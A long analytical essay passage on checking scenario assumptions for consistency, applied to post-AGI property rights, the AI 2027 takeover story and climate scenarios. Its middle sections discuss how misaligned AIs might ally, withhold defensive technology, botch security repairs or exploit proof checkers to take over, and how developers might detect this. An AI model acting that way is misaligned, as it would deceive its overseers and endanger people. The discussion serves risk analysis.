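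The second half of the dilemma is weaker, because trading programs already buy and sell shares in their owners' names. The first half can hold without any theft. If AI systems start with 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 10% a year while human wealth grows by 7%, they will own half of everything after about 166 years, even though every person can still use and sell what they had. "Property claims honoured" and "people own most of the capital" are therefore separate assumptions, and a checker needs a factor for each.

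Property rights could hold without the income from property reaching humans, even if AI systems have no legal rights. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, gives the example of a philanthropist who leaves a fortune to a foundation that AI systems run for the sake of scientific progress. The foundation's property remains legally protected, but no human receives any of the income because the foundation reinvests all of it.

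Mowshowitz also doubts that unlimited inequality can coexist with voters who control the state, because he expects they would redistribute wealth on a massive scale. If voters had lost control, whoever took it would decide what the owners kept.

Kulveit (2026), in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, criticises economic models in which technology changes radically but institutions stay the same. A property right is often just an entry in a database, and it has value because a state is able and willing to enforce it. He therefore rejects assuming both that AI changes everything and that the state goes on protecting owners as it does now. The takeoff matrix used earlier in effect reflects the same view, since it makes property depend on the law.

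In a comment under Trammell and Patel's essay, Kulveit argues that the state would change because it would no longer need human officials and soldiers. Like Forethought, he expects AI to end that dependence, and he thinks revolts and elections would lose their force at roughly the same time.

Trammell and Patel anticipated some of this. They suggest that people who aren't needed for production might still have power because they could cause destruction, for example with engineered viruses, and that a political system might be able to distribute this power safely. Kulveit replies that viruses threaten humans far more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. Such a state would also have a reason to keep its human population small or confined. His reply is convincing, at least for a state that has little reason to care about its people.

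Kulveit writes that in the worst cases, economists' assumptions are contradictory "or at least anticorrelated", meaning that each makes the other less likely. For example, some economists argue that people will keep their jobs because AI will be busy with more valuable work, while also assuming that anyone can cheaply run another copy of the AI. Trammell and Patel don't argue this. Kulveit puts the probability of their central assumptions at about 1%, and he criticizes them for not saying in the essay that their scenario is very unlikely.

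He also multiplies probabilities, much as the earlier example of a ten-step story does. By his calculation, ten assumptions with a 60% chance each all hold in only about 0.6% of cases. Unlike the earlier example, this treats the assumptions as independent, which they probably aren't. Two assumptions with a 60% chance each could both hold with a probability anywhere from 20% to 60%, depending on whether they undermine or support each other. Working AI alignment and a functioning state may well support each other, which would make the scenario likelier than his calculation suggests.

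### If property survives

Trammell and Patel say that they are only exploring what follows from Piketty's model in a world where capital drives growth, and they discuss redistribution on the condition that democracy lasts. They never state as plainly that inequality will grow only if property still means something after full automation. Reading their claim as conditional in this way is the obvious defence of the essay, but Patel gave no condition when he shared it, writing that full automation "will probably lead to ever-increasing inequality".

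Someone who claims "if A, then B" isn't committed to A, so showing that A is unlikely, or even impossible, doesn't refute the claim. In standard logic, every claim with an impossible condition is true. If property can't survive, that includes "if property survives, inequality will vanish", which makes such claims worthless but not inconsistent.

A scenario is different, because it describes a world in which A and B both happen. It contradicts itself if the parts of A can't hold together, or if B destroys A. A reader commenting on *Dos Capital* argues that B does destroy A, because runaway inequality leaves many people with no stake in the existing order, and property rights have never survived that for long. If so, a critic can accept the essay's conditional claim that inequality grows without limit if property survives, and still reject the scenario because that inequality would end property.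 Even then, property could last for decades, because inequality takes time to build up, but it couldn't last forever.

If the condition is possible but unlikely, how much that matters depends on what the reader wants to do. Patel's "probably" is justified only if the condition is more likely than not, or if extreme inequality could also come about in some other way. Kulveit's 1% is far below 50%. A saver might reasonably care less about the odds. One commenter on *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* advises preparing for futures that could last a long time and that people can do something about, and mostly ignoring those in which everyone soon dies.

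A government can't ignore the other futures so easily, because a policy that suits one may do harm in another. For example, economists who assume that people keep their wealth may recommend taxing human consumption. Mowshowitz points out that if AI systems own capital too, taxes that fall only on humans would speed up the transfer of wealth to AI. Kulveit accepts narrow models with a stated scope, but he wants forecasts and policy advice to account for every consideration that could reverse the result. The essay recommends a global tax on capital, so it should meet the stricter standard.

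### What could protect the owners

AI that follows its owners' instructions or the law would remove one threat to private property, but if the strongest AI obeys a single leader, everyone else's property depends on that leader's wishes. Astral Codex Ten suggests that governments could require AI systems to put the government's orders above those of the company that made them. Ordinary democratic rules might then continue to apply if voters still controlled the government.

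A state could also protect private property by enforcing claims to it, even against the most powerful actors. The previous section covers whether a state could do this against an actor with a decisive lead in capabilities, and economic models don't help answer that question. Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, told Patel that his and Trammell's models include no political economy.

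AI systems might also respect human property because they rely on property rights themselves. Guive Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, argues this in an interview with Filan (2026), *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. He proposes letting AI systems with lasting goals earn wages and own property. He compares people after automation to Alaskans, whose property is worth roughly a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could change the constitution and take it, but then every state would fear being next. Similarly, weaker AI systems might oppose robbing humans because they expect to become obsolete too, and stronger ones might not want to frighten the weaker ones they employ.

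Assadi also cites Soviet Russia, where industrial output fell by 80% after the Bolsheviks seized land and factories. But output collapsed because the people who lost their property, or feared losing it, were the ones doing the work, so the example is weak evidence about what would happen if people who produce nothing lost theirs. Filan similarly objects that AI systems could respect the property of everyone who contributes something and take it from those who don't, a group that would include only humans. Assadi answers that an AI which expects to retire or become obsolete would not want such a rule. This answer works only if AI keeps improving and older systems can't upgrade themselves. Filan adds that a strong AI would gain more from robbing weaker AIs than a human conqueror gains from robbing other people, because it could run copies of itself on their computers.

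Even if Assadi is right, his proposal changes Trammell and Patel's scenario. In their essay, AI entrepreneurs are capital that people own and leave to their children. Under Assadi's proposal, people could own land, chip factories and companies, but not AI systems. He mentions a compromise in which developers get part of an AI's earnings. The richest families might still do very well, but they would have to compete with the AI systems for everything else.

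### Taxes and seizures

Voters could stop inequality from growing without abolishing property. In the example above, this would require an annual tax of about 1.4% on the wealth of the richest 1%, paid to everyone else as shares that they keep. Both groups' wealth would then grow by 8.6% a year, and the richest 1%'s share would stay at 54%. Mowshowitz regards aggressive wealth taxes as a mild form of not respecting property. Under the definition used here, however, the tax still honours the owners' claims, because they can use and sell most of what they had and continue to get richer.

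Trammell and Patel think such a tax would be harder to collect after automation, because robot factories could operate anywhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and all new investment goes to the other. If capital earns a yearly return of *r*, the low-tax country has twice as much of it as the high-tax country when

2 × (1 + *r*)ᵗ = 3

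This takes more than eight years at a 5% return, but only seven months at 100%. The essay therefore calls for an international agreement, but acknowledges that a tax haven might soon outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

Governments could also give people capital instead of regular payments. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* finds that both policies can produce the same after-tax incomes, but predicts that with regular payments, capital owners would lobby to keep the payments from rising as fast as their profits. Imas also worries about people depending on an elected official for their basic needs. Shares would give people a stronger legal claim than payments would. But if Kulveit is right about what a claim is, a state that could stop the payments could also cancel the shares.

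### Where a pairwise check is enough

A checker can see some of these conflicts just by comparing two assumptions, but others depend on something else in the scenario.

| One assumption | Another assumption | Mark | What decides the doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government seizes what people owned | Property claims are honoured | X | – |
| People own all AI systems outright | AI systems keep their own wages | X | – |
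| Machines can do all the work | Property claims are honoured | K | whether anyone is able and willing to enforce the claims |
| The strongest AI is indifferent to human claims | Property claims are honoured | K | whether states can stop it, or it needs the property system itself |
| Voters control the state | Inequality grows without limit | K | whether states can tax capital that moves abroad |
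| AI systems may own property | People own most of the capital | K | whether AI-owned capital grows faster |

The third row pairs full automation with honoured property claims, which is the pair in dispute. Adding a third yes-or-no factor, whether anyone is able and willing to enforce those claims, gives eight combinations. The critics' argument rules out only the one with full automation, honoured property and no enforcer. A checker who marks the pair with an X also removes the combination Trammell and Patel need, in which somebody does protect the owners. A dash keeps both, including the one without an enforcer, which can't last.

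A scenario that relies on an enforcer to pass has to keep that enforcer in place throughout. In the table of wealth shares, the richest 1% take a hundred years to go from 54% to 95%. If property claims have a 1% chance of collapsing each year, the probability that they survive the century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a 90% chance of survival, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.1%. Trammell and Patel partly address this by supposing that AI might lock in a more stable world, so a scenario based on their essay has to explain who would lock it in and why they would protect other people's fortunes.

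## Can one AI race ahead while everyone else's defences stand still?

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the leading AI, Consensus-1, kills almost everyone with a plague in mid-2030. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks the rest of the story makes such an easy victory hard to believe. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he objects that the leading AI gains "godlike economic and destructive powers" while everyone else's economic strength and defences stay roughly where they were. He calls this assumption incompatible with the scenario's own infographic, which shows cures for cancer and ageing by 2029.

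Most critics at the time disputed the scenario's dates. Buterin also expects slower progress, but he sets that aside and accepts, for the sake of argument, nearly everything that happens before the final attack.

### What clashes with what

To state the objection, we need to add a sixth factor to the earlier list, civilian technology, which is either "familiar" (close to that of 2025) or "transformed" (able to cure ageing). The race ending combines transformed technology, a decisive gap and confined defences in 2030. Buterin accepts that the last two fit together, since defence is unrealistic "precisely in those worlds where one actor gets very far ahead". The objection is to combining transformed technology with confined defences, because a society that can cure ageing should also be able to protect itself against infection.

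The defences Buterin has in mind are mostly ordinary: cleaner air in buildings, tests that tell people within hours that they are infected, and treatments that strengthen the immune system. Buterin roughly guesses that these would cut the spread of an airborne disease by factors of 4, 3 and 1.5:

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

Someone with measles infects about 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune. An 18-fold cut would bring this down to one or fewer, so outbreaks would die out. But Buterin's stated range starts at 10, and a tenfold cut wouldn't stop measles. The estimate also assumes that nearly everyone has the equipment. Buterin agrees that this is unrealistic for 2025, but *AI 2027* has robot factories. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories and solar panels by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters into buildings.

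These defences wouldn't have to work perfectly. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a good chance of partial failure might deter it. Suppose Consensus-1 values its present position at 90% of the value of total victory, and a failed attack at zero. Attacking then makes sense only if the chance of success is above 90%.

### Three preconditions

Buterin names three conditions that the defences depend on.

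| Precondition | Buterin's case for it | In the race ending |
|---|---|---|
| Local authorities run physical security, and the leader doesn't control them all | It could go either way, depending on whether governments all rely on one supplier | Officials and generals depend on the leading AI's advice |
| The leader can't hack everyone's defences at once | Software makers with strong AI can find their own flaws before release | The story leaves this open |
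| The leader doesn't control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves | Officials could have AI advisers loyal to them, which would help them see through manipulation | The authorities nearly always accept the AI's recommendations |

If all three conditions fail, defences can stay confined no matter how advanced civilian technology becomes. By Buterin's own list, then, the clash depends on these conditions, and at least the first and third appear to fail in the race ending. Buterin's complaint is partly that pessimists assume, without argument, that the second and third are lost causes.

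### All the best AIs on one side

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answered, "I don't see the contradiction." In Kokotajlo's reading of the race ending, the leading companies and their AIs spend 2028 buying, joining or crushing their competitors. The new technologies do appear, but nearly all come from AIs that work together towards goals their makers never intended.

The story also answers the argument about the second-strongest AI. That AI belongs to DeepCent, the Chinese company, and is also misaligned. It makes a deal with its American counterpart instead of protecting anybody.

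The AI researcher Abram Demski made a similar point in the discussion under Kokotajlo's post. If AI builds every advanced defence, and the best AIs are allied, they can fail to produce the defences that would stop them, or produce poor ones. Demski doubts that more competitors would help much, because even hundreds of companies would train their systems with similar methods on similar data. A government that bought defences from five suppliers might then find the same flaw in all of them.

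Kokotajlo accepts that a friendly superintelligence could prepare against any particular attack quickly enough, but thinks it probably couldn't overcome a six-month lead. Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader while AI was speeding up AI research, and if at least one of them had trustworthy AI. But Kokotajlo expects the work of making AI trustworthy to set a company back by more than three months on its own.

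Kokotajlo also distinguishes surviving an attack from winning a war. France, for example, might build a power grid that no AI can hack and still lose to an army of robots made in the United States and China. But he concedes that real events would probably be messier than the clean victory in the story, which the team kept simple partly to limit its length.

### Would anyone notice the missing defences?

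Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, gave two reasons for more optimism. One is that physical construction is slow both for an AI planning a takeover and for its opponents. If both need years to build what they want, a rival six months behind still has time.

Suppose the leader attacks *A* months after its AI becomes able to plan the attack. A rival reaches the same ability *L* months after the leader and then needs *D* months to build defences. They are ready in time if

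*L* + *D* ≤ *A*

OpenBrain has Agent-4 by September 2027, and the plague comes about 33 months later. If Agent-4 already has the necessary ability, which is a generous assumption, a rival six months behind has 27 months to build defences. A three-month lag would give it only three months more, so Davidson's argument is strong on the story's own dates. But the leader chooses when to attack. If it saw the filters being installed and struck after 12 months, a six-month lag would take up half the available time. The leader would also keep improving its weapons, so defences designed against Agent-4 might fail against its successors.

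Davidson's other reason is that withholding technology is risky for an AI, because people may notice the missing ideas and retrain it. A developer could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for theirs. If only the experts listed a good idea, that would be evidence that the AI was withholding it. Davidson doubts that OpenBrain would go to this much trouble, and the test can catch the AI withholding only ideas that human experts can think of.

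Kokotajlo replied that the AI could fund plenty of impressive defensive projects and neglect the few that mattered. Some employees would be suspicious, but they couldn't prove bad intent or persuade enough colleagues. Lukas Finnveden, another co-author of the report on coups, thought the test would have a substantial effect if all of OpenBrain insisted on it. Kokotajlo agreed, but he had imagined leaders who already trusted their AI. Whether withholding works therefore depends on how much the developer trusts its AI, so the checker should record that too.

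The alliance among the AIs might also break. Davidson asked why a misaligned AI wouldn't side with humans and inform on the others, since humans have courts that could enforce a deal. The commenter Thane Ruthenis answered that humans couldn't enforce a deal with a superintelligence or check that it was genuine. Finnveden supports offering such deals but doubts that humans would credibly promise AIs a large share of future resources.

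### The factor that removes the clash

The missing factor is who controls the technology that spreads. We can add it to the four-factor takeoff matrix from the section on cross-impact balance. Suppose transformed technology pushes defences towards "widespread" by a constant 3 when people independent of the leader control it, and by 0 when the leader does. The 3 is invented, like the other numbers in that matrix. A decisive gap pushes defences towards "confined" by 2, so with independent control the net push is 3 − 2 = 1 towards "widespread".

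| Who controls the technology | Consistent combinations |
|---|---|
| The leader | narrow, binds, widespread, honoured |
| | decisive, nominal, confined, ignored |
| People independent of the leader | narrow, binds, widespread, honoured |
| | decisive, nominal, widespread, ignored |

The 2030 race ending is consistent if the leader controls the technology and inconsistent if independent people control it. Any push above 2 gives the same result. The last row is only marginally consistent, because the gap's two states tie. That row roughly describes the world of Kokotajlo's French example, where people have good defences but the leader could still defeat them.

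So the story is consistent if Consensus-1 and its predecessors control the new technology, one of the unstated assumptions noted earlier. The slowdown ending describes a merger of the American projects, but Kokotajlo supplied one for the race ending only in the discussion, three months after publication. A checker working from the text alone should mark "transformed" and "confined" with a K and ask the author, "Who builds the defences?"

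Control over new inventions doesn't fully explain the absence of defences, because good air filters were on sale before the story began and no AI can withhold those. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, suggested a simpler reason, which is that people seldom build defences in advance. Even Covid-19 didn't lead to massive investment in them. If Yudkowsky is right, defences could stay confined even in a technologically advanced world with no hostile AI, which is another reason to prefer a K to an X.

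Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write an alternative scenario of three to five pages, and predicted that the hard part would be explaining who builds the protective tools and when. A reader who posts as shanzson wrote one in which an alarming event leads governments to regulate superintelligence heavily and almost ban it. This could happen, but it doesn't answer Kokotajlo's question, because the defences no longer have to withstand a superintelligence.

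### How far the rivals trailed in 2026

People arguing over whether the lag is three months or six can use existing measurements, most of which concern open-weight models. A city or a small country could download and run these without asking a foreign company. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares them with the best closed models on an index of general ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers the skills needed to attack computer systems. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, some public and some private.

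| Source | What it measured | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | general ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | cyber ability, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | cyber ability, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

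The private benchmarks suggest that the other figures may be too small, perhaps because developers can tune a model to tests they have seen. AISI found the shorter lag on brief tasks and the longer one on simulated multi-step attacks, which are closer to what a defender would face. It had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the gap narrowed on its tests. The October figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which uses different tests from AISI's, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again. CAISI, the US government's evaluator, judged that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was "still significantly less capable" in cyber than the strongest closed American models.

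In Epoch AI's data for spring 2026, the best public models from the leading American companies (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta) were within about 4 points of one another. The average gap between open and closed models was 8 points, or four months, so 4 points is about two months. The uncertainty in each score is larger than this 4-point gap, and the comparison leaves out any models the companies haven't released.

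On this measure, the American companies met Kokotajlo's three-month condition in spring 2026. But the condition applies to a later period, when AI is speeding up AI research and each month of lead matters far more. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent is only two months behind, and its AI still joins the other side. A small gap therefore supports Buterin's view only if the AI close behind is also trustworthy, which none of these tests measures.

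When open-weight models lag behind the strongest closed model, the effect on defenders depends on whether that closed model is in friendly hands. If it is, defenders have time to prepare before attackers can download something equally good. If the closed model is itself hostile, defenders who rely on open-weight models start months behind. Developers partly control how long the lag lasts. According to Axios (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai decided in August to hold back GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it strengthened the model's safeguards.

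### Finding flaws and fixing them

Buterin's second precondition requires defenders to repair their software before an attacker can exploit it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 partners early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. The slow part used to be finding flaws, but now it is checking, reporting and repairing them. Epoch AI found a similar surge in public records, where 21 large organisations disclosed 262% more serious flaws in May than the 2025 baseline. It cautions that some of the increase may come from more people looking.

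Anthropic (2026) maintains a dashboard that tracks flaws its models found in open-source software, whose code anyone can read. The figures are for 2 November.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Repaired, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

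Maintainers had repaired about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Many reports were recent, so the final share should be higher, but a repair doesn't protect anyone until users install it. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier noted in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been repaired, and criticised Anthropic for not releasing details. He also disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws.

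Attackers can benefit from the same delay. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. Open-weight models have helped defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, thinks that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Another interviewee, Papadatos, thinks attackers adapt faster, because a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change tactics in a week.

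This evidence supports Buterin on what defensive AI can do and Yudkowsky on how slowly people put it to use. It doesn't show that attackers are winning, because nobody knows how many of the unrepaired flaws attackers have found. All of it is about software, which people can copy at almost no cost. Air filters have to be made and installed, so they would probably spread more slowly unless robots did the work.

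In the world of *AI 2027*, AI could also review and repair the flaws, which would remove the human bottleneck. But it would also remove the people who might catch a repair that a hostile AI had deliberately botched, which is Demski's worry. Buterin prefers formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires. *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer* (Inabinet, 2026) reports that he expects AI to make it one of the most important tools in cybersecurity. It would help here because a defender can check the proof without trusting the AI that wrote it. Ruthenis had argued a year earlier that a superintelligence would exploit bugs in the proof checker, or mislead people about what the proven program does. A small checker that people wrote before such an AI existed would reduce the first danger.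 To address the second, people would have to write the specification themselves and understand what it leaves out.

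## How the methods have performed

People who recommend consistency checks tend to make four claims at once: the checks find conflicting assumptions that experts missed, they uncover neglected futures, their results match later events, and they lead to better decisions. Each claim needs its own evidence, and most of the existing evidence comes from energy and climate research.

### Clashes in the climate panel's storylines

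In 2000 the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. Six modelling teams built them from four storylines about how population, wealth, technology and politics might develop. The panel called all 40 equally valid and gave them no probabilities.

In *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, Schweizer and Kriegler (2012) afterwards scored the internal consistency of the four storylines, using a CIB matrix of influences between the factors, and found that it varied widely. In an earlier account of this research, *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report*, Schweizer explains that some of the scenarios described self-reinforcing trends, while others described unstable or transitional situations.

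That is a reason not to treat the scenarios as equally plausible descriptions of long-term trends. It doesn't make any of them impossible, although a century is a long time for a transition to last.

The A1T scenarios combine the fast growth of the A1 storyline with mostly non-fossil energy. They became much more consistent when Schweizer strengthened the influence of global environmental policy on the energy system. So A1T seems to depend on this stronger influence, a condition that its description could have included. Similarly, a takeoff scenario that combines a decisive lead with binding law may depend on law-following AI.

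*Telling better stories* (Kemp-Benedict 2012), a commentary on the study, concluded that CIB should be useful for the next round of climate scenarios. It also warned that the worldview of whoever fills in the matrix affects the results, and that the formalism can hide this. A poor score may therefore mean that a storyline contradicts itself, or only that its writers and the scorers disagree about how the world works. To find out which, someone would have to ask the writers to fill in the matrix themselves.

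Later projects used CIB to build scenarios from the start. *New outlooks in traceability and consistency of integrated scenarios* (Kosow, 2015) examines two of them. One was a demonstration for Germany's environment agency, which needed matching assumptions about the country in 2030 for a group of environmental models. The other combined CIB with a water system simulator to explore the water supply of Lima, Peru, up to 2040. Kosow observed both projects, studied their documents, conducted 32 interviews and rated the results from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high).

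| What Kosow rated | Germany | Lima |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency within each scenario | 6 | 5 |
| Consistency across the set of scenarios | 6 | 4 |
| Agreement between the written and numerical versions | does not apply | 4 |
| Agreement between the CIB matrix and the simulation model | not compared | 2 |
| How easily outsiders could trace the assumed influences between factors | 2 | 2 |
| How easily the project's own method experts could trace them | 6 | 6 |

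The high scores in the first two rows are weak evidence that CIB works. Kosow measured consistency by CIB's own rule, so scenarios produced directly by a CIB calculation were bound to score well. Kosow also worked at ZIRIUS, the group that maintains the method, and had no comparison project that built its scenarios another way.

The lower scores are more informative. Lima lost points because its team abandoned the CIB result for one of the four scenarios to keep the support of the people involved. In both projects, the assumed influences were no longer visible once the teams had turned the combinations into stories and numbers. Takeoff stories can depart from their rules in the same way, as some of the Centre for Future Generations' stories appear to have done.

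### Futures that the experts left out

Schweizer and Kriegler also found that the IPCC's set of scenarios under-represented storylines in which development relies heavily on carbon. According to Schweizer, these futures were perfectly consistent, stayed so when the judgements in the matrix changed, and might produce higher emissions than any scenario in the set.

The IPCC did consider carbon-intensive growth, and had two groups of such scenarios within A1, one based on coal and the other on oil and gas. It merged them into a single "fossil intensive" group while its summary for policymakers was going through approval. A consistency check can show that a set of scenarios underrepresents some kind of future, but not whether experts or the approval process caused this.

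*Socio-technical energy scenarios* (Weimer-Jehle, Vögele and colleagues, 2020) cites this study and two others that compared CIB with the usual approach, in which a group discusses the facts and trends and then writes stories from its own judgement. The comparisons seem to confirm that CIB regularly generates futures that such groups overlook. Weimer-Jehle invented CIB, and the paper reviews what users have written about it, including their complaints.

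Such comparisons can easily favour CIB. If a group can present only four scenarios and a CIB program returns eleven, the comparison counts at least seven as missed by the group, however good its judgement. It would be fairer to have each side submit the same number of scenarios and let outsiders judge which set omits more of the important possibilities.

CIB can also help by ruling out inconsistent futures. Vögele and others used it to study how the cost of making steel in China and Germany might differ by 2030. They reported that simply combining all the possible assumptions would have produced a misleading range.

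Climate researchers tried CIB again when they were designing successors to the IPCC's scenarios, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways. The plan called for five types of world, which differ in how hard it is to cut emissions and how hard it is to adapt to a warmer climate. To choose the factors, the team sent a survey to 74 experts, of whom 25 replied in time. The result was a list of 13, including income, population, carbon intensity and quality of governance. With three states each, they give

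3¹³ = 1,594,323 combinations

and 13 × 12 × 9 = 1,404 judgements. The team divided the judgements among 19 experts by field, so that nobody had to supply more than 216. Those who came to a workshop managed 108 in an hour or less.

The team then kept the 1,000 most consistent combinations, less than 0.1% of the total. Their inconsistency scores ran from 0 to 9, compared with 93 or more for the worst combinations. All five planned types of world appeared among the 1,000, but 850 belonged to the three types in which cutting emissions and adapting are about equally hard, and only 150 to the two mixed types.

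Because several experts had scored many of the same factors, the team could split the scores into two panels and compare the results. In both panels, poor governance coincided with great difficulty in adapting, a useful finding because the large climate-economy models often leave governance out. A second finding, that a very innovative world could use its inventions to cut emissions without getting better at adapting, appeared in only one panel. The number of combinations of each type also depended on how the team measured the difficulty of cutting emissions and the difficulty of adapting.

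### One good world in four million

The Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, has applied CIB to the whole world. *Polycrisis Core Model* (Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) describes 11 factors, including energy, health, war and type of government. The factors have 45 possible states in total, which gives 4.05 million combinations. The team made more than 1,800 judgements about how these states would influence one another in 2040.

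Eleven combinations were consistent. The team groups nine of them as "Illiberal Decline", with low growth, high inequality and considerable violence. The tenth, "Mad Max", is a general collapse. The eleventh, the "Hope attractor", has strong democracy, low violence and a breakthrough in clean energy.

Few people would have put that last world on a list of stable futures for 2040, so this looks like a clear case of CIB finding a neglected one. The calculation shows that such a world would be internally consistent if the judgements are right. It doesn't show that the judgements are right or that anyone can reach that world, so *Polycrisis Core Model, v3.0* (Homer-Dixon, 2026) goes too far in calling it "neither speculative nor aspirational".

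There is some reason to doubt these results. The Institute rates each state from 0 to 4 for human wellbeing, and in the April 2026 version the Hope attractor gets 41 of the 44 available points, while Mad Max gets 7. The crowd's matrix for renewable energy also produced one world where nearly everything is good and another where nearly everything is bad, and its respondents may have rated what sounds good together. The nine scenarios between Hope and Mad Max suggest that the Cascade matrix reflects more than this.

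The scores also measure how confident the team was in an influence, not how strong the influence is, so a weak influence that the team is sure of can get a 3 while a strong but uncertain one gets a 0. The analyst can't tell from the sum of these scores which way the combined influences push.

The list of consistent worlds has changed little between versions, but the number of combinations that lead to each by succession has changed a lot. *Pathways to the Hope Attractor* (Homer-Dixon, 2026) gives the latest figures.

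| | August 2025 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent combinations | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Combinations that lead to the Hope attractor | 11,118 | 51,733 | about 67,000 |
| Share of all combinations | 0.3% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| Combinations that lead to collapse | 539,844 | 688,451 | about 677,000 |

The team changed its succession rule between the first two versions. In 2025 all inconsistent factors switched at once, whereas in 2026 only the most inconsistent one switches, and only to a state the team considers reachable from its current state. The matrix seems to have changed too, because the energy supply in the collapse scenario is different. Whatever the mix of causes, the figure rose sixfold within a year, which makes it hard to read as a measure of humanity's chances.

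The Institute also had Anthropic's Claude fill in a separate matrix, which took eight hours. Claude's scores matched the team's exactly in 40% of cases and were within one point in 86%. Its matrix gave six consistent worlds, five bad and one nearly identical to the Hope attractor. This partly makes up for the lack of published cell-by-cell comparisons, but Homer-Dixon gives only the totals. Without the individual scores, the 86% is hard to interpret, because a matrix of all zeros would also be within one point of every −1, 0 and 1. Claude may also have seen many of the team's scores already, because the team had put an earlier matrix online a year before.

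### Consistent or different?

Some researchers would choose scenarios for their diversity instead of their consistency. They look for a small set of scenarios that differ as much as possible, so that planners prepare for a wide range of conditions. Consistency is a poor guide to diversity because the most consistent combinations of assumptions may be nearly identical.

The nine Illiberal Decline scenarios of 2025 contain such copies. The scenarios fall into four groups whose members differ in only one factor, such as how much the climate warms. All nine therefore also depend on ties. A factor's scores come only from the other factors, so if two consistent combinations differ in one factor alone, that factor's two states must have equal scores.

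The team merged the nine because they lie close together on its wellbeing scales, but two of them differ in seven of the 11 factors.

| Factor | One scenario | Another scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Government | strong autocracy | illiberal democracy |
| World order | consolidated blocs | fragmentation |
| Conflict | war between states | widespread violence by other groups |
| Information technology | managed rollout | limited rollout |
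| Food | today's global industry | production that varies by region |
| Energy | dependence on fossil fuels | oil and gas past their peak |
| Transport | adequate for now | fragmented and failing |

A defence ministry would prepare very differently for these two worlds, even if people are about equally miserable in both. Someone selecting a diverse set of scenarios would therefore treat them as separate scenarios.

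Diversity has the opposite weakness, because it does not rule out inconsistent combinations. The 16 combinations of the four-factor takeoff matrix form eight pairs of exact opposites, all equally diverse, so diversity alone gives no reason to prefer one pair over another. One pair consists of the two consistent combinations, while another pairs "decisive, binds, confined, honoured" with "narrow, nominal, widespread, ignored". A planner might still want the second pair, since it includes the disputed combination of a decisive gap with binding law.

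The two approaches can work together. The climate pathways team accepted combinations with small inconsistencies, then looked among them for different types of world. Weimer-Jehle and colleagues quote a paper by Carlsen, a proponent of the diversity approach, that recommends using it alongside CIB.

A strict filter can also harm the discussion before anyone chooses scenarios. The same review reports a worry that CIB may exclude futures that people could learn from discussing, if only as visions. It suggests letting participants write down their visions first, then using CIB to identify the obstacles to them. A takeoff author could do the same with an idea that seems absurd, treating each inconsistent factor as a question to answer rather than a reason to delete the idea.

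In the other study, Schweizer looked for limits for American electricity demand in 2050 by collecting reasons why it might turn out very high or very low. In the high case, plug-in hybrid cars alone added about 40% to a projection of past trends. The resulting range was much wider than the government's. But Schweizer listed new demands such as cars, air conditioning and desalination, and not data centres, which AI has since turned into a major source of new demand. Looking for extremes doesn't protect against a missing factor any better than a consistency check does.

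### Did events bear the verdicts out?

Schweizer writes that the study of the IPCC's scenarios "anticipated" observations that global emissions were tracking the highest rates the panel had considered. Emissions had risen fast as world energy use grew by 3.3% a year from 2002 to 2006, more than twice as fast as in the previous decade, and coal's share of it increased.

But the observations that Schweizer cites appeared between 2006 and 2008, and the dissertation was finished in 2010. The CIB result therefore agreed with data that already existed and may have influenced the judgements. Growth in emissions also slowed in the 2010s, so a comparison made ten years later would have looked less impressive.

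Even a genuine forecast would have proved little here. The CIB analysis found only that carbon-intensive development could sustain itself, and that finding would have stood even if emissions had fallen after 2010. The comparison does show that the type of future the IPCC under-represented wasn't far-fetched, which is a good reason to have included more scenarios of that type.

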